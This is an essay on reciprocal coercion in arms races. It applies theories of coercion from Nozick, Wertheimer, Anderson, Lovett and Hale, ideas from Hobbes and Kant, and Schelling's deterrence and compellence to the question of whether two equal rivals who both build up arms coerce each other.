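# Reciprocal Coercion in Arms Races: Who Coerces Whom When Every Rival Presses and Is Pressed

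## What mutual pressure in an arms race is, and what counts as coercion

An arms race is a contest in which rivals, usually states, enlarge or improve their arsenals in response to one another. Each government commonly says that the other side's buildup forced its own. This is a claim of coercion, and a government can use it to complain about its rival, to excuse itself to everyone else, or simply to explain why its weapons exist. It is hard to know what to make of such claims when each rival makes one against the other.

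Suppose that two states, A and B, have a hundred missiles each, and that both double their stocks in the same year. Each state's defence minister tells parliament that the other state's programme left no alternative. Neither can show that the other moved first, since each state ordered its new missiles on reports that the other was about to. In this symmetrical race, the two states are equally strong, want the same things and had the same options, so whatever A can say about B, B can also say about A. Actual races are usually unequal in some respect, but it is hard to judge how much the inequality matters without first knowing what to think about the symmetrical case.

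### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the way A and B frighten each other a "security dilemma". Herz (1950) coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* for groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each group has reason to fear that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to be safe. That power makes its neighbours less safe, and their preparations for the worst give the first group fresh cause for fear. The historian Herbert Butterfield developed a very similar idea at about the same time, in *History and Human Relations* (1951). *`To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008) recounts that he saw no prospect of statesmen and diplomats ever overcoming the suspicion that drives the process.

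*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the definition of the dilemma that later writers quote, which is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows or move to a quieter district without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have measures like that. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German navy would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could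 hold their colonies and trade hostage, so the British navy was an "instrument of coercion" whether Britain intended it or not.

Jervis's phrase applies the idea of coercion to what a fleet can do, without any threat or demand. Herz similarly writes that groups "are driven" to acquire power and that the insecurity of others "compels them" to prepare, but in his account no person does the compelling. Kiener's *Coercion* reports that almost all philosophers of coercion assume that only a person or a group can exert it, not mere circumstances. If the pressure on A comes from the situation it shares with B, A may be right that it had no choice but wrong that B took the choice away.

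Scholars disagree about how strong this pressure is. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, restates Jervis's view that it varies, depending on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. On Rosato's view, nearly every great power could easily plead "no choice" at any time.

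Two arsenals can also grow at the same time without either causing the other to grow. Suppose A doubles its arsenal because it fears a third state, and B doubles its own because its missile makers have influence in the legislature. A chart of the two stockpiles would look like the chart of an arms race, but neither state is responding to the other. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* defines the dilemma as one in which a state's precautions make others less secure and lead them to respond in kind. The action-reaction claim is that each side's past or expected buildup causes the other's. In the sense that matters for coercion, an arms race is a pair of buildups for which this claim is true. We can test the claim by asking whether A would still have doubled its arsenal if B had not built up and A had not expected it to. If so, B did not cause A's buildup,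 even if A's government says it did.

A government will often arm partly because of pressure from its rivals. Jervis observes that pressure from a military-industrial complex can make arms attractive for their own sake, but a government under such pressure may also fear its rivals.

### Nozick's conditions

Sustained philosophical work on coercion began with a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* traces most later discussion back to it. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry names the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, with which each side aimed to deter the other, among the things that fed philosophers' interest. The stock examples are robbers and employers all the same. Nozick asked what must be true for one party, P, to coerce another, Q. Somewhat simplified, his answer was that P coerces Q if and only if:

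1. P aims to keep Q from doing a certain thing.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to that claim, if Q does the thing, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than not doing it.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do the thing.
6. Part of Q's reason for holding back is to make that consequence less likely.

Coercing somebody *into* an act fits the same form, because it means stopping them from not doing it. The robber, for example, stops his victim from keeping the wallet.

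Each condition excludes some case that resembles coercion. Kiener imagines a victim who thinks the robber's gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. The sixth condition fails because she complies for the wrong reason. Berkovski's teaching handout *Coercion* (2026) adds a case in which a speaker says "one more step and you are dead", meaning that he will shoot. The listener sees a loose rock above him and stops because he mistakes the threat for a warning. Nozick's fuller list therefore requires Q to know that P has threatened him.

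Under the fifth condition, coercion has to succeed, so if Q defies P, P has only attempted it. Most writers agree with Nozick on this, but some, such as Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that someone can use unsuccessfully. Nozick also left out direct physical force, which others count as coercion, but this matters little for A and B because neither launches its missiles.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

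Condition 3 alone does not distinguish a robber from a travel agent, because both attach a consequence to what the other person does. The usual way to tell them apart is to compare each proposal with a baseline, the situation used to judge whether the proposal makes its recipient worse off. Someone who keeps her wallet can normally expect to go unharmed, so the robber's proposal to harm her if she keeps it would put her below the baseline and is a threat. Someone who pays nothing normally gets no holiday, so the agent's refusal leaves her at the baseline, and the agent's proposal is an offer.

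Nozick called the baseline the normal or expected course of events, and "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. In his best-known example, a slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave has done. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if, and only if, the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer relative to what the slave can predict, but a threat relative to what the owner owes him, which includes not beating him at all. Most people judge that the slave who performs the task acts under coercion, and that judgment doesn't follow from the predictive baseline.

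Nozick's own solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers when the predicted and moral baselines differ. The slave prefers the moral one, so he faces a threat. Michael Gorr let the recipient's preferences decide in every case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that customers would like free electricity, so on Gorr's view a company that cuts off people who do not pay would be coercing them. Berkovski would instead keep a morally neutral baseline and say that the slave owner has made an immoral offer. David Zimmerman proposed comparing the recipient's situation with what it would have been had the proposer not actively interfered. His example is an employer who pays castaways a pittance and also stops them from building boats.

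Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the most prominent attempt to decide on moral grounds what counts as coercion, and it uses two tests. The first is whether the proposer says he will make the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, which for Wertheimer often means violating her rights. The second is whether she has any reasonable choice except to give in. Kiener illustrates the second test with a threat to trample someone's flowers unless he kills a stranger. The threat is wrongful, but it does not entitle him to kill. If the threat is instead to cut off his arm unless he damages a car, he may well be entitled to damage the car.

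A theory like Wertheimer's is a moralized account, because one must judge what is wrongful or owed before one can say whether anyone has coerced anyone. Its defenders note that an employer's threat "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercive, while "do your job or I will fire you" seems not to be. Its critics cite the police officer who tells a gunman "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer is within his rights, yet he certainly seems to be coercing the gunman. The dispute will matter for A and B, since each believes that it, like the officer, is within its rights to make its threats.

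### A and B under the conditions

None of these philosophers is writing about arms races in the passages above, so what follows is an inference from their tests. Here B takes P's place and A takes Q's. A says that B forced it to double its missiles. For A to be right, B must have kept it from staying at a hundred.

Two of the conditions for coercion are fairly easy to establish. B's new missiles are credible because A can count them, and A doubles partly to make an attack less likely, which is the kind of reason coercion requires. It is unclear what B demanded, whether B communicated anything, what B was aiming at, and which baseline to use.

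Of these, the demand is the biggest problem for A's case. A robber wants his victim's wallet, but B would have much preferred that A not build the second hundred missiles it says B forced it to build. Anderson, in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, calls what the robber says to his victim a "demand/threat". In the plain case, B may menace A, but it does not demand that A build missiles. B might instead demand a border province, and A might double its missiles so that it can keep refusing. Then B has tried to coerce A, but A has armed to resist rather than to give in, so by Nozick's fifth condition B has failed. In ordinary speech, a shopkeeper who buys steel shutters after a visit from a protection gang can say that the gang forced him to buy them, but Nozick's analysis as it stands does not allow this.

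B does want A to refrain from one thing, attacking. If B's missiles are part of the reason A does not attack, the conditions for coercion come much closer to being met, and in both directions. But that concerns who holds whom back from war, and does not show that either made the other build weapons.

It is doubtful whether arming communicates a threat, because a state can put a missile in a silo without saying anything. Nozick did consider people who deter others without speaking, by making the consequences of an act plain to anyone. Berkovski suggests that much depends on their purpose. If they did this openly to prevent the act, the other party can say "he forced me not to", but if they had some other purpose, the other party has only met with an obstacle.

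Explicit statements do not always help either. Suppose B announces that if A goes to two hundred, B will follow. This gives A a reason not to build, so if A builds anyway, it has defied B and can hardly say that B made it do so. Whether the announcement is a threat depends on B's reasons, as Nozick's case of an employer and a union vote illustrates. An employer who would rather stay in business if the union won, but commits himself to closing to frighten the voters, is threatening them. One who would close if the union won, and says so only to inform the voters, is warning them. The disputed case is the employer who would close after a union win whether or not he announced it, but announces it to sway the vote. A government that would match its rival in any event, and says so in the hope of holding the rival back, is in the same position as that last employer.

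Nozick required that part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence be that it makes refusal worse in Q's eyes. He did not in the end insist that P must want Q to comply. Berkovski gives the example of a robber who has bet a friend that his victim will refuse. If the victim hands over the money, the robber has coerced him, even though he hoped to win the bet. B therefore meets Nozick's condition only if it doubled partly to make standing still worse for A. If B acted only out of fear, the harm to A's position was a side effect, like the threat the British fleet posed to German trade. B would meet the condition if it meant to make A ruin itself by building, but in a symmetrical race either both rivals have this purpose or neither does.

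The baseline is in doubt. It could be what A could have predicted or what B owed A. If rivals nearly always arm, then on the first baseline B's doubling left A about where it expected to be. The second depends on whether B had any duty to stay at a hundred, which a treaty ceiling would create. Without a ceiling, B will say that every state may provide for its own defence, in which case there was no threat on either baseline. B's doubling would still count as a threat only under a rule like Gorr's, since A would certainly prefer that B had not armed. Under that rule, there would be a threat against B as well.

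The starting point for the comparison also matters, and each side likes to measure from just before the other's last move. Glaser finds a slip of this kind in the theory of the security dilemma. Jervis had said in an earlier book that a state that arms ends up less secure because its rivals arm in reply. Glaser notes that this explains why the state is less secure than it was just after its own buildup, but not why it should be less secure than before anybody built. If A and B both go from one hundred to two hundred, each has lost the lead it would have had by building alone, but it takes a separate argument to show that either is worse off than at the beginning.

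Officials can choose their comparison in the same way. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints, considered building a railway towards the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. It examined what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, and it recommended building. If both built, it said, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off than at present. Jervis remarks that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would build. Leaving out that case makes the Russian railway the baseline for comparison, so building looks necessary.

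Wertheimer's first test repeats the question of what B owed A. His second, whether A had a reasonable alternative, is partly a matter of fact, and Jervis is more helpful on it than the philosophers are. A state that can survive a surprise attack has time to wait and need not match every weapon a rival builds. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, safe on its island, could be fairly relaxed about disturbances on the Continent, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not safely wait until an aggressor had revealed itself. Americans disagreed about the same point when they considered a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had enough margin to let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. A's plea that it had no choice is weak if its first hundred missiles are hidden at sea and much stronger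 if they stand in an open field, though A may have to justify putting them there.

### What it would mean for the claims to cancel

When A and B each say "they forced us", saying that the two claims cancel could mean that neither has a complaint against the other, that neither has an excuse towards outsiders, or that neither buildup explains the other. Philosophers already distinguish the complaint from the excuse. Kiener reports a view, taken from Mitchell Berman, that "coercion" has different functions when it names a wrongful interference and when it reduces someone's blame, and that a threat may be serious enough for one but not the other. He adds a further use, in which coercion makes consent invalid, which would matter for a treaty that a state signed under pressure. Whether one buildup explains the other is a question for political science, and the answer doesn't depend on who is to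 blame.

In the simple case of A and B, each has done to the other exactly what it complains of, so one may well think that neither is entitled to complain. Even if that is right, each side's fear of the other's missiles still explains why it ordered its own, much as two people who lean against each other each keep the other upright.

The explanations can also fail. Suppose both governments had decided to double their arsenals for domestic reasons, and both broke a treaty ceiling by doing so. Neither buildup would explain the other. But if Lamond is right, against Nozick, that coercion need not succeed, each state could still complain that the other put it under wrongful pressure, even though the pressure changed neither state's decision.

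A rival can also have a valid complaint without having an excuse, or the reverse. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break a person's window unless he kills somebody else. The threat wrongs him but does not begin to excuse the killing. Suppose A and B threaten each other's fishing boats, and each responds with warhead tests upwind of a neutral country, C. Both may have a real complaint against the other, but C can reject both excuses because protecting some fishing boats matters too little to excuse the fallout. Now suppose instead that A and B each build only what they are entitled to build, and that neither has any other way to be safe. Neither wrongs the other, so neither has a complaint. Yet if C's ships must take a longer route around the new test ranges, each might still plead necessity, a plea that courts sometimes have to judge when people harm others to escape a danger that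 nobody created on purpose.

Such pleas are only loosely called "excuses." Strictly speaking, a person has an excuse when the act was unintended or beyond their control, and a justification when the act was permissible in the circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that most people who yield to threats do so deliberately and must therefore appeal to justification. Governments that order missiles after months of budget hearings surely act deliberately too, so when they say "we had no choice," they usually mean that they made the right choice.

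One answer to A and B is that neither coerces the other, because equals who make no demands and stay within their rights put no wrongful pressure on anybody. Another is that both do, because each leaves the other worse off and without a tolerable alternative, and being mutual doesn't lessen the pressure. A third is that only one side coerces, because the two make the same claims but one arms from fear and the other for gain. A fourth is that both have forfeited the right to plead coercion and must answer to the people outside the race whom it endangers, a position that doesn't require deciding whether either coerces the other.

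## The view that equal rivals do not coerce each other

People who think that neither A nor B coerces the other can grant that both governments are frightened and that each has spent heavily because of the other, but they deny that this is enough for coercion. A robber also makes a demand, has the upper hand, and threatens something he has no right to do, and his victim can complain afterwards of being wronged. A race between equals may have none of these features, and each absence supports a separate argument. Some of these arguments would show that no coercion took place, and others only that neither state may complain of it.

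### Buildups without demands

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, uses "threat" only where one party demands that another do or not do something and indicates that it will act against the other's interests if, and only if, the other does not comply. He calls an announcement that harm is coming regardless a "plain threat", and he leaves plain threats out of his analysis. If B puts a hundred new missiles in its silos without making a demand, they are at most a plain threat.

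The case is stronger because B does not want A to respond. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, proposes that one party has power over another to the extent that trying to get the other to do something makes the other more likely to do it. When B's buildup drives A to two hundred missiles, B has affected what A does, but it would be odd to call that control, because A has done the opposite of what B wanted.

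But states can make demands implicitly, and sometimes they make them openly. In February 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to see whether Germany would slow its naval building. In return, the German government wanted a promise that Britain would stay neutral if Germany found itself at war. British leaders must have seen the connection between the fleet and this request. Britain refused, and Germany went ahead with more ships.

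The example is a weaker objection than it seems. Germany wanted Britain to stay neutral, not to build more battleships. By building them, Britain was resisting a demand, as A does when it arms to keep a border province.

The lack of a demand is therefore strong evidence against the claim that either rival coerced the other into building arms. One of them may still have been trying to coerce the other into something else. To find out, we have to look at what each government asked for while it was building.

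### Equal power

Anderson argues that most philosophers since Nozick have looked for coercion in the pressure that a threat puts on the victim's will. He prefers an older approach, which he finds in writers such as J. R. Lucas and Hans Kelsen. On this approach, a coercer creates or draws on a power advantage over another person and uses it to close off much of what that person could otherwise do. Police officers and Mafiosi are typical coercers, whose threats work because everybody knows they can lock people up or injure them. The victim must also be unable or unwilling to use the same powers in return. Anderson does not discuss arms races, but this condition seems to fail whenever two parties are equally able and willing to hurt each other, however frightened they are.

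He explains why the advantage matters with a case in which Smith demands fifty dollars from Jones and threatens to smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Whether the threat is credible depends on whether Jones could keep the car in a garage, what Smith would lose by smashing it, and whether Jones could do equal or worse damage in return or rely on the police and the courts. Analyses like Nozick's give these facts little attention. If Smith has no general advantage over Jones, we need a further explanation of why the risk of retaliation doesn't undermine his threat.

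A, facing B, is like a Jones who has no police to call but owns a sledgehammer. Anderson says that a target can defeat an attempt at coercion by neutralizing the coercer's power through pre-emption, defence or threats of retaliation. If A matches B's buildup to neutralize B's power, and succeeds, then on Anderson's account A has prevented coercion. Calling the cost of preventing it "coerced" would be a looser use of the word, though A's minister may well feel that the cost was forced on the country.

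This view is harder to accept when two gunmen face each other across a room, each aiming a pistol at the other's chest and shouting "drop it". They are equally powerful, yet neither dares to move, and each would say that the other was keeping him there. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagined a whole society of such people in a 2018 paper, which MacRae recounts in *Does domination require unequal power?* In Schmidt's Wild West, people have equal power but live at one another's mercy, because there is no law, nobody avenges the dead, and everyone is such a good shot that whoever fires first almost certainly kills.

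Anderson's reasoning about retaliation does not cover people like these, because a target who is killed cannot retaliate. He notes that retaliation may be unlikely when carrying out a threat kills or seriously disables the target. Equals can neutralize each other's threats only if each could still retaliate after being attacked first, so having the same number of missiles isn't enough. If A and B both keep their missiles in an open field, either might destroy the other's in a surprise attack, and they are in much the same position as Schmidt's gunslingers. If both hide them at sea, each must expect a devastating response to any attack. Anderson's earlier *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* observes that the prospect of massive retaliation generally makes a demand less credible. The argument from equal power is therefore strongest when the arsenals are safest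 from attack, which is also when a government has the least reason to say that it had to build more weapons.

A defender might reply that even Schmidt's gunslingers are in danger without being under anyone's control. Lovett points out that a mugger who can get his victim's wallet could also have made him jump, run away or dance. A gunman who gives such an order to an equally armed opponent is likely to be given the same order in return. The mugger therefore has a kind of control over his victim that neither gunman has over the other, although a gunman in this position still cannot lower his arm.

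Lovett takes up symmetrical threats directly, and his conclusion differs from the one that Anderson's conditions suggest. He argues that coercion is wrong because of the unequal power that a threat creates. Before a mugger draws his gun, using it would be very risky, since he could go to prison or meet a victim who is also armed. Once he has drawn it, he has already taken those risks, and ordering his victim about adds little to them. For that moment he has power over his victim somewhat like a master's power over a slave, and Lovett thinks that people have a claim against such treatment even when it is brief.

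Lovett then considers Bill and Wyatt, two gunslingers who at the same time threaten to shoot each other over any sign of disrespect. He accepts that they coerce each other, because his working definition counts any threat of violence meant to make someone do something. He admits the definition is probably not a very good one. In his view, though, neither man wrongs the other, because neither has more power. If A and B exchanged explicit threats from equal positions, Anderson's conditions would imply that neither coerced the other, at least where both could retaliate. Lovett's view would imply that both did and that neither could complain of it.

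Lovett allows one exception. If Bill or Wyatt intended to subordinate the other, he did wrong, much as an attempted murderer does wrong even if the victim survives. This exception matters a good deal for arms races because rivals often want more than parity. If A and B each doubled in the hope of gaining superiority, and ended up equal only because both had that hope, each can complain about the other's attempt.

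Other philosophers doubt that equality removes the wrong at all. They mostly debate domination, which many define as arbitrary or unchecked power to interfere with someone, whether or not anyone uses it. According to Lovett, Schmidt holds that people in a symmetrical standoff wrong each other, and Philip Pettit counts people as dominated whenever someone has power over them, even if they have equal power in return. Lovett's counterexample is a loving couple, each of whom would be devastated if the other left.

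MacRae argues against Schmidt that if equals could dominate each other, domination would no longer involve inferior status or mastery, and the concept would poorly explain what is wrong with having a kindly master. He concedes that someone could accept these results and revise the concept. He quotes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) as calling domination an unjust "imbalance of power", but the entry's wording has moved away from his position, and since a revision in September 2025 its opening definition has referred only to unjust power.

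The loving couple is a poor guide to people who may shoot each other. Lovett says the Wild West, where people may do so, is bad because it is unsafe, and that people want to enjoy what they have in safety. Lovett thus agrees with A's minister that B had made A unsafe, which is all the minister claimed. The minister never said that B had become A's master.

Rivals may also end a race with equal power after being unequal along the way. For example, B's new missiles might enter service in the spring and A's only in the autumn, with A finishing first the next time. Lovett discusses two Vikings, Sven and Bjørn. Sven enslaves Bjørn for twenty years, and after an uprising Bjørn is Sven's master for the next twenty. They have equal power over their whole lives, but Lovett thinks it absurd to conclude that their relations were never objectionably unequal. He thinks it matters who has power over whom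 at each moment. If he is right, two rivals who take turns in the lead, and use it, may each have a complaint even if their power is equal overall.

Defenders of the equal-power argument have a fairly good reply. Having more missiles does not always mean having more power, since A's first hundred may be enough to devastate B in return. An advantage also does not coerce anyone merely by existing. Anderson says that a large man and a small, unarmed woman can deal with each other as equals, provided he gives her meaningful assurances that he is not disposed to use his strength against her. And in the simplest symmetrical case, where both states double their arsenals in the same year, the lead that each feared never appears. Each armed so that the other could not coerce it. That may be an excellent reason for arming, but the coercion never happened. The reply is weaker in a long race with real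 gaps, because governments seldom give assurances that their rivals find meaningful.

### Arming within one's rights

On a moralized account, A and B must each show that the other threatened something wrongful, and international law seems to make this difficult. *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) concerned American military action against Nicaragua and support for rebels there. The United States alleged that Nicaragua's militarization was excessive and proved its aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice called it irrelevant and inappropriate to rule on this allegation (paragraph 269). It said that international law has no rules limiting the level of a sovereign state's armaments except those that the state has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise", and that this holds for all states without exception.

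If moral rights follow the law here, A never had a right to a neighbour with only a hundred missiles, so B's doubling left A no worse off than A had a right to be. Lovett makes a similar point about ordinary competition. Someone who opens a coffee shop may put other shops out of business, and the best candidate for a job may leave the others with few decent options, but neither wrongs their competitors. A's own doubling was also lawful, so its government hardly needs the excuse that it was forced to build.

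The comparison with coffee shops holds only while states do not use their missiles to threaten or coerce each other. Paragraph 269 concerns how many weapons a state may have. A separate rule, in Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, forbids states to threaten force against one another. Elsewhere in the same judgment, the Court was not satisfied that American military manoeuvres near Nicaragua's borders had, in the circumstances, broken the rule against threats, so a display of weapons does not automatically break it. But the Court also described coercion as the very essence of unlawful intervention in matters that a state may decide freely, including its foreign policy. Paragraph 269 therefore does not justify using even a lawful arsenal to dictate a neighbour's foreign policy.

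States have accepted some duties about armaments by treaty. In Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on measures to end the nuclear arms race. A rival that refuses to negotiate may be breaking that promise even if it obeys every numerical limit on its missiles.

Weapons may be coercive even where they break no rule. Blackmailers often threaten to do legal things, such as telling a husband about his wife's affair. Anderson objects more generally to the idea that armed self-defence is not coercive because it is justified. He says few would object to calling the same technique coercive if someone used it to stop a person from jumping a queue, although queue-jumping, like an attack, is unjustified. He would say that the defender's coercion is justified, and that the technique is the same in both cases. If a state can coerce with missiles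 at all, it seems it can do so with missiles it is fully entitled to own.

Anderson does not think that every kind of strength is coercive. He discusses William Edmundson's example of a 98-pound weakling who builds muscle until the local bully no longer wants to bully him. Anderson says we need not hold that the weakling has coerced anyone if his new strength only serves to block attacks, but the case would be different if he used it, or threatened to use it, to disable the bully. Anderson bases this distinction on a person's aims and techniques, and he admits that defence can shade into offence. Missiles are hard to count as purely defensive, because they protect their owners mainly by threatening to destroy other countries. A could more easily claim to have coerced nobody if it had spent its money on shelters.

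Defenders of a moralized account can answer that blackmail is wrong because the blackmailer demands something for his silence, and that B has demanded nothing. This is a fair answer, but it makes the argument from rights depend on B making no demand. Once B makes one, the legality of its missiles does little to settle whether it is coercing its rival.

### Hobbes and Kant on rivals without a common law

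Thomas Hobbes begins chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) by arguing that people are equal enough for the weakest to kill the strongest, by trickery or with the help of others. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing and cannot both have it become enemies. Each distrusts the other, and the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", or mastering as many others as one can until nobody left is strong enough to be dangerous. Some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, so even those who would gladly live within modest bounds must increase their power, because they could not survive long on defence alone. Hobbes says kings are always in this condition. He compares them to gladiators pointing their weapons at each other, by which he means the forts and guns on their frontiers and their spies in neighbouring countries.

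Hobbes concludes that where there is no common power there is no law, and where there is no law there is no injustice. A and B have nobody above them, so by this reasoning neither can wrong the other by arming, or even by launching a surprise attack that kills millions. Most people who think that A has no complaint about B's missiles would not want to rely on an argument that also denies A a complaint about a massacre. Hobbes is more useful on how fear works. Anderson and Lovett appeal to equality to show that a standoff involves no coercion, or no wrong, but in *Leviathan* the standoff begins because the parties are equal.

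Immanuel Kant also denies that such rivals wrong each other, but he holds that people who cannot avoid living side by side ought to leave the state of nature and enter a condition governed by public law. He makes both claims in section 42 of his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), which appeared in English in *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, and calls the second the postulate of public right. He holds that rightful relations between people are possible only in a civil legal condition, and *The Postulate of Public Right* emphasises that he treats this as a postulate of practical reason. Ripstein (2009) notes in *Force and Freedom* that Kant, unlike Hobbes, does not focus on the empirical defects of the state of nature.

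Kant says that until people enter a civil condition, nobody has to leave another's possessions alone unless the other assures them of equal restraint. Nor do they have to learn the other's intentions from bitter experience, because we can all see in ourselves the human inclination to dominate others. People may coerce those who by their nature already threaten them with coercion. If they intend to stay in this lawless freedom, they do one another no wrong when they fight, since what holds for one holds for the other, as if they had agreed to it. But Kant adds that they do wrong in general, and in the highest degree, by wanting to remain in a condition where nobody is secure against violence.

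Kant comes very close here to saying that the complaints of A and B cancel. He adds in a footnote that an enemy who breaks the terms of a surrender, and mistreats the garrison as it marches out, cannot complain if his opponents later do the same to him. Yet he says both sides do wrong, because together they take away all validity from the idea of right. If they don't wrong each other, the wrong must matter to someone else, and this is relevant to what rivals owe outsiders.

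Just before Kant says in section 42 that the parties do each other no wrong, he says that they may coerce each other. On this reading Kant, like Lovett, holds that equals coerce each other but that neither has grounds for complaint, so he does not support the view that equals do not coerce each other at all.

Kant's reason for dismissing the complaint also applies only to parties who intend to stay as they are. When he applies the doctrine to states in section 54, he says that neither wrongs the other insofar as neither wants anything better. Suppose A has proposed a ceiling of a hundred missiles, with inspectors on both sides, and B has refused. A apparently does want something better, so it is hard to see why Kant's reason should still count against A's complaint.

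Some states have a stronger complaint under section 56, where Kant lists the threats that give a state in this lawless condition a right to go to war. One is another state's being the first to prepare for war. Another is a menacing growth in that state's power, for instance by acquiring territory, which he says wrongs a weaker neighbour before the stronger state has done anything. A defender can fairly reply that this does not apply to the symmetrical case, since neither A nor B armed first, neither is weaker, and neither has offered a ceiling on arms. But then the argument covers only equal rivals who armed at the same time and are content to keep racing, whereas a government that says "they forced us" nearly always adds that it would rather not have raced.

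## The view that each rival coerces the other

Someone can accept that A and B are equally strong, and that each was entitled to its missiles, and still think that each coerces the other. On this view, a party under pressure can also exert pressure. Robert Hale, a law professor at Columbia, gave the best-known argument of this kind, though he was writing about wages.

### Hale's owners and workers

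In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) replied to the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought a market economy exposed people to very little coercion. Hale argued that a worker without property takes a job because he has to eat, and the law forbids him to eat somebody else's food, farm somebody else's land or run somebody else's machines. Owners can lift these prohibitions, but usually do so only for people who have earned money by working for one of them. The worker takes the job to escape something worse, so Hale says that the owner, with the law's help, coerces him. He says that the owner of a bag of peanuts likewise coerces someone who pays five cents for it, although very little is at stake.

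Hale argues that workers can also coerce their employer. An employer would give his workers enough to keep them efficient regardless of what they wanted, just as he feeds his horses. If he pays them more than that, he does so from generosity or because he is afraid they will leave. In the second case he is submitting to their will, which Hale considers coercion. He concludes that everyone's income depends on how much coercive power they have compared with others, and he calls the whole arrangement "mutual coercion".

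Hale expected people to dislike the word "coercion." He thought they denied that innocent acts were coercive because the word sounds improper, and he insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. He also thought the ordinary use of the word was circular, because people have a vague feeling against some kind of pressure, decide that it is coercive, and then condemn it for being coercive. To avoid this, he used the word without any moral judgment, the opposite of Wertheimer's moralized account. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, reports that the word also makes military professionals uneasy because it suggests blackmail, and that they may resist the idea that they threaten people even when they fully understand deterrence.

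If Hale is right, B's legal right to its missiles helps justify B's pressure on A but does not show that the pressure is absent. Equality does not remove the pressure either. A worker's power to quit limits what the employer can get out of him, but the employer still gets something. Hale could even accept Lovett's view that equals do not wrong each other, since that view is only about when coercion is wrong.

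It is less clear what each rival coerces the other into doing. Hale compares wages with the food a slave owner gives his slaves so that they will work well. The owner may feed them reluctantly, but Hale says only the facts of nature press on him, not another person's will. Wages are different because workers want them and can back up that wish. So Hale's broad idea of coercion still requires the coercer to want what he gets. The missing demand is therefore as much a problem for A's claim under Hale's theory as under Nozick's. But if each rival refrains from attacking because of the other's missiles, the two are in much the same position as Hale's employer and worker. This comparison is an inference, since Hale was not writing about arms races.

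Hale also rejects the common view, which would help B, that a man makes no threat if he plans to do something lawful for his own good and then accepts money to change his mind. Hale thinks this confuses whether the man deserves the money with how he got it. Suppose B built its missiles purely from fear and later gives some of them up in return for a border province. Nozick would ask what B intended when it built them, but Hale would say that A gave up the province to be rid of the missiles, whatever B had intended.

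### Whether the amount of coercion is fixed

Some reformers wanted to transfer control of factories from their owners to public officials, a guild or a union. Hale said that this would neither add to nor subtract from the constraint that people exercise with the government's help, but would only give the power to constrain to different people. Zwolinski (2026), in *Are markets coercive?*, calls this Hale's symmetry thesis, which holds that every distribution of property rights involves coercion and that changing who holds the rights shifts coercive power without changing its total.

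The thesis applies only partly to missiles. If the lead passes from B to A, an advantage has changed hands, as control of a factory might. If both double their arsenals, their relative strength stays the same, and on Hale's reasoning neither should be able to get more out of the other than before. But while somebody has to decide who may use a factory, A and B could both scrap the extra missiles, and each would then have less to threaten the other with. Rivals can therefore increase or reduce the total amount of coercion between them, even if Hale was right that a country cannot do this by reassigning its factories.

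### Deterrence, compellence and buildups

Mutual coercion is easiest to see where both sides have nuclear weapons and each says openly what it will do if the other attacks. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) quotes a Soviet warning, issued less than six weeks before President Kennedy's address on the Cuban missile crisis, that nobody could now attack Cuba and expect to go unpunished, and that such an attack would be the beginning of the unleashing of war. The American government had threatened for years to answer a Soviet attack. Unlike B's silent doubling, such threats specify what the other side must not do and what will happen if it does, so if each government holds back partly because of them, each coerces the other even by Nozick's demanding list of conditions.

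The economist Schelling separated two kinds of coercive threat. Deterrence is meant to keep an adversary from starting something, and compellence, a word he introduced, is meant to make the adversary do something. In the chapter *The Art of Commitment* he explains the difference with two cars. I can block your way by parking in front of you, and then it is up to you whether we collide. If you want me to move, you have to drive at me fast enough that only I can prevent the crash. Someone who deters can set up the danger and wait, preferably forever. Someone who compels usually has to start doing something harmful and be able to stop when the other side gives in. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can keep putting off compliance.

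By this test, most buildups look more like deterrence. B deploys its missiles and waits, without setting a deadline or telling A what it must do to have them removed.

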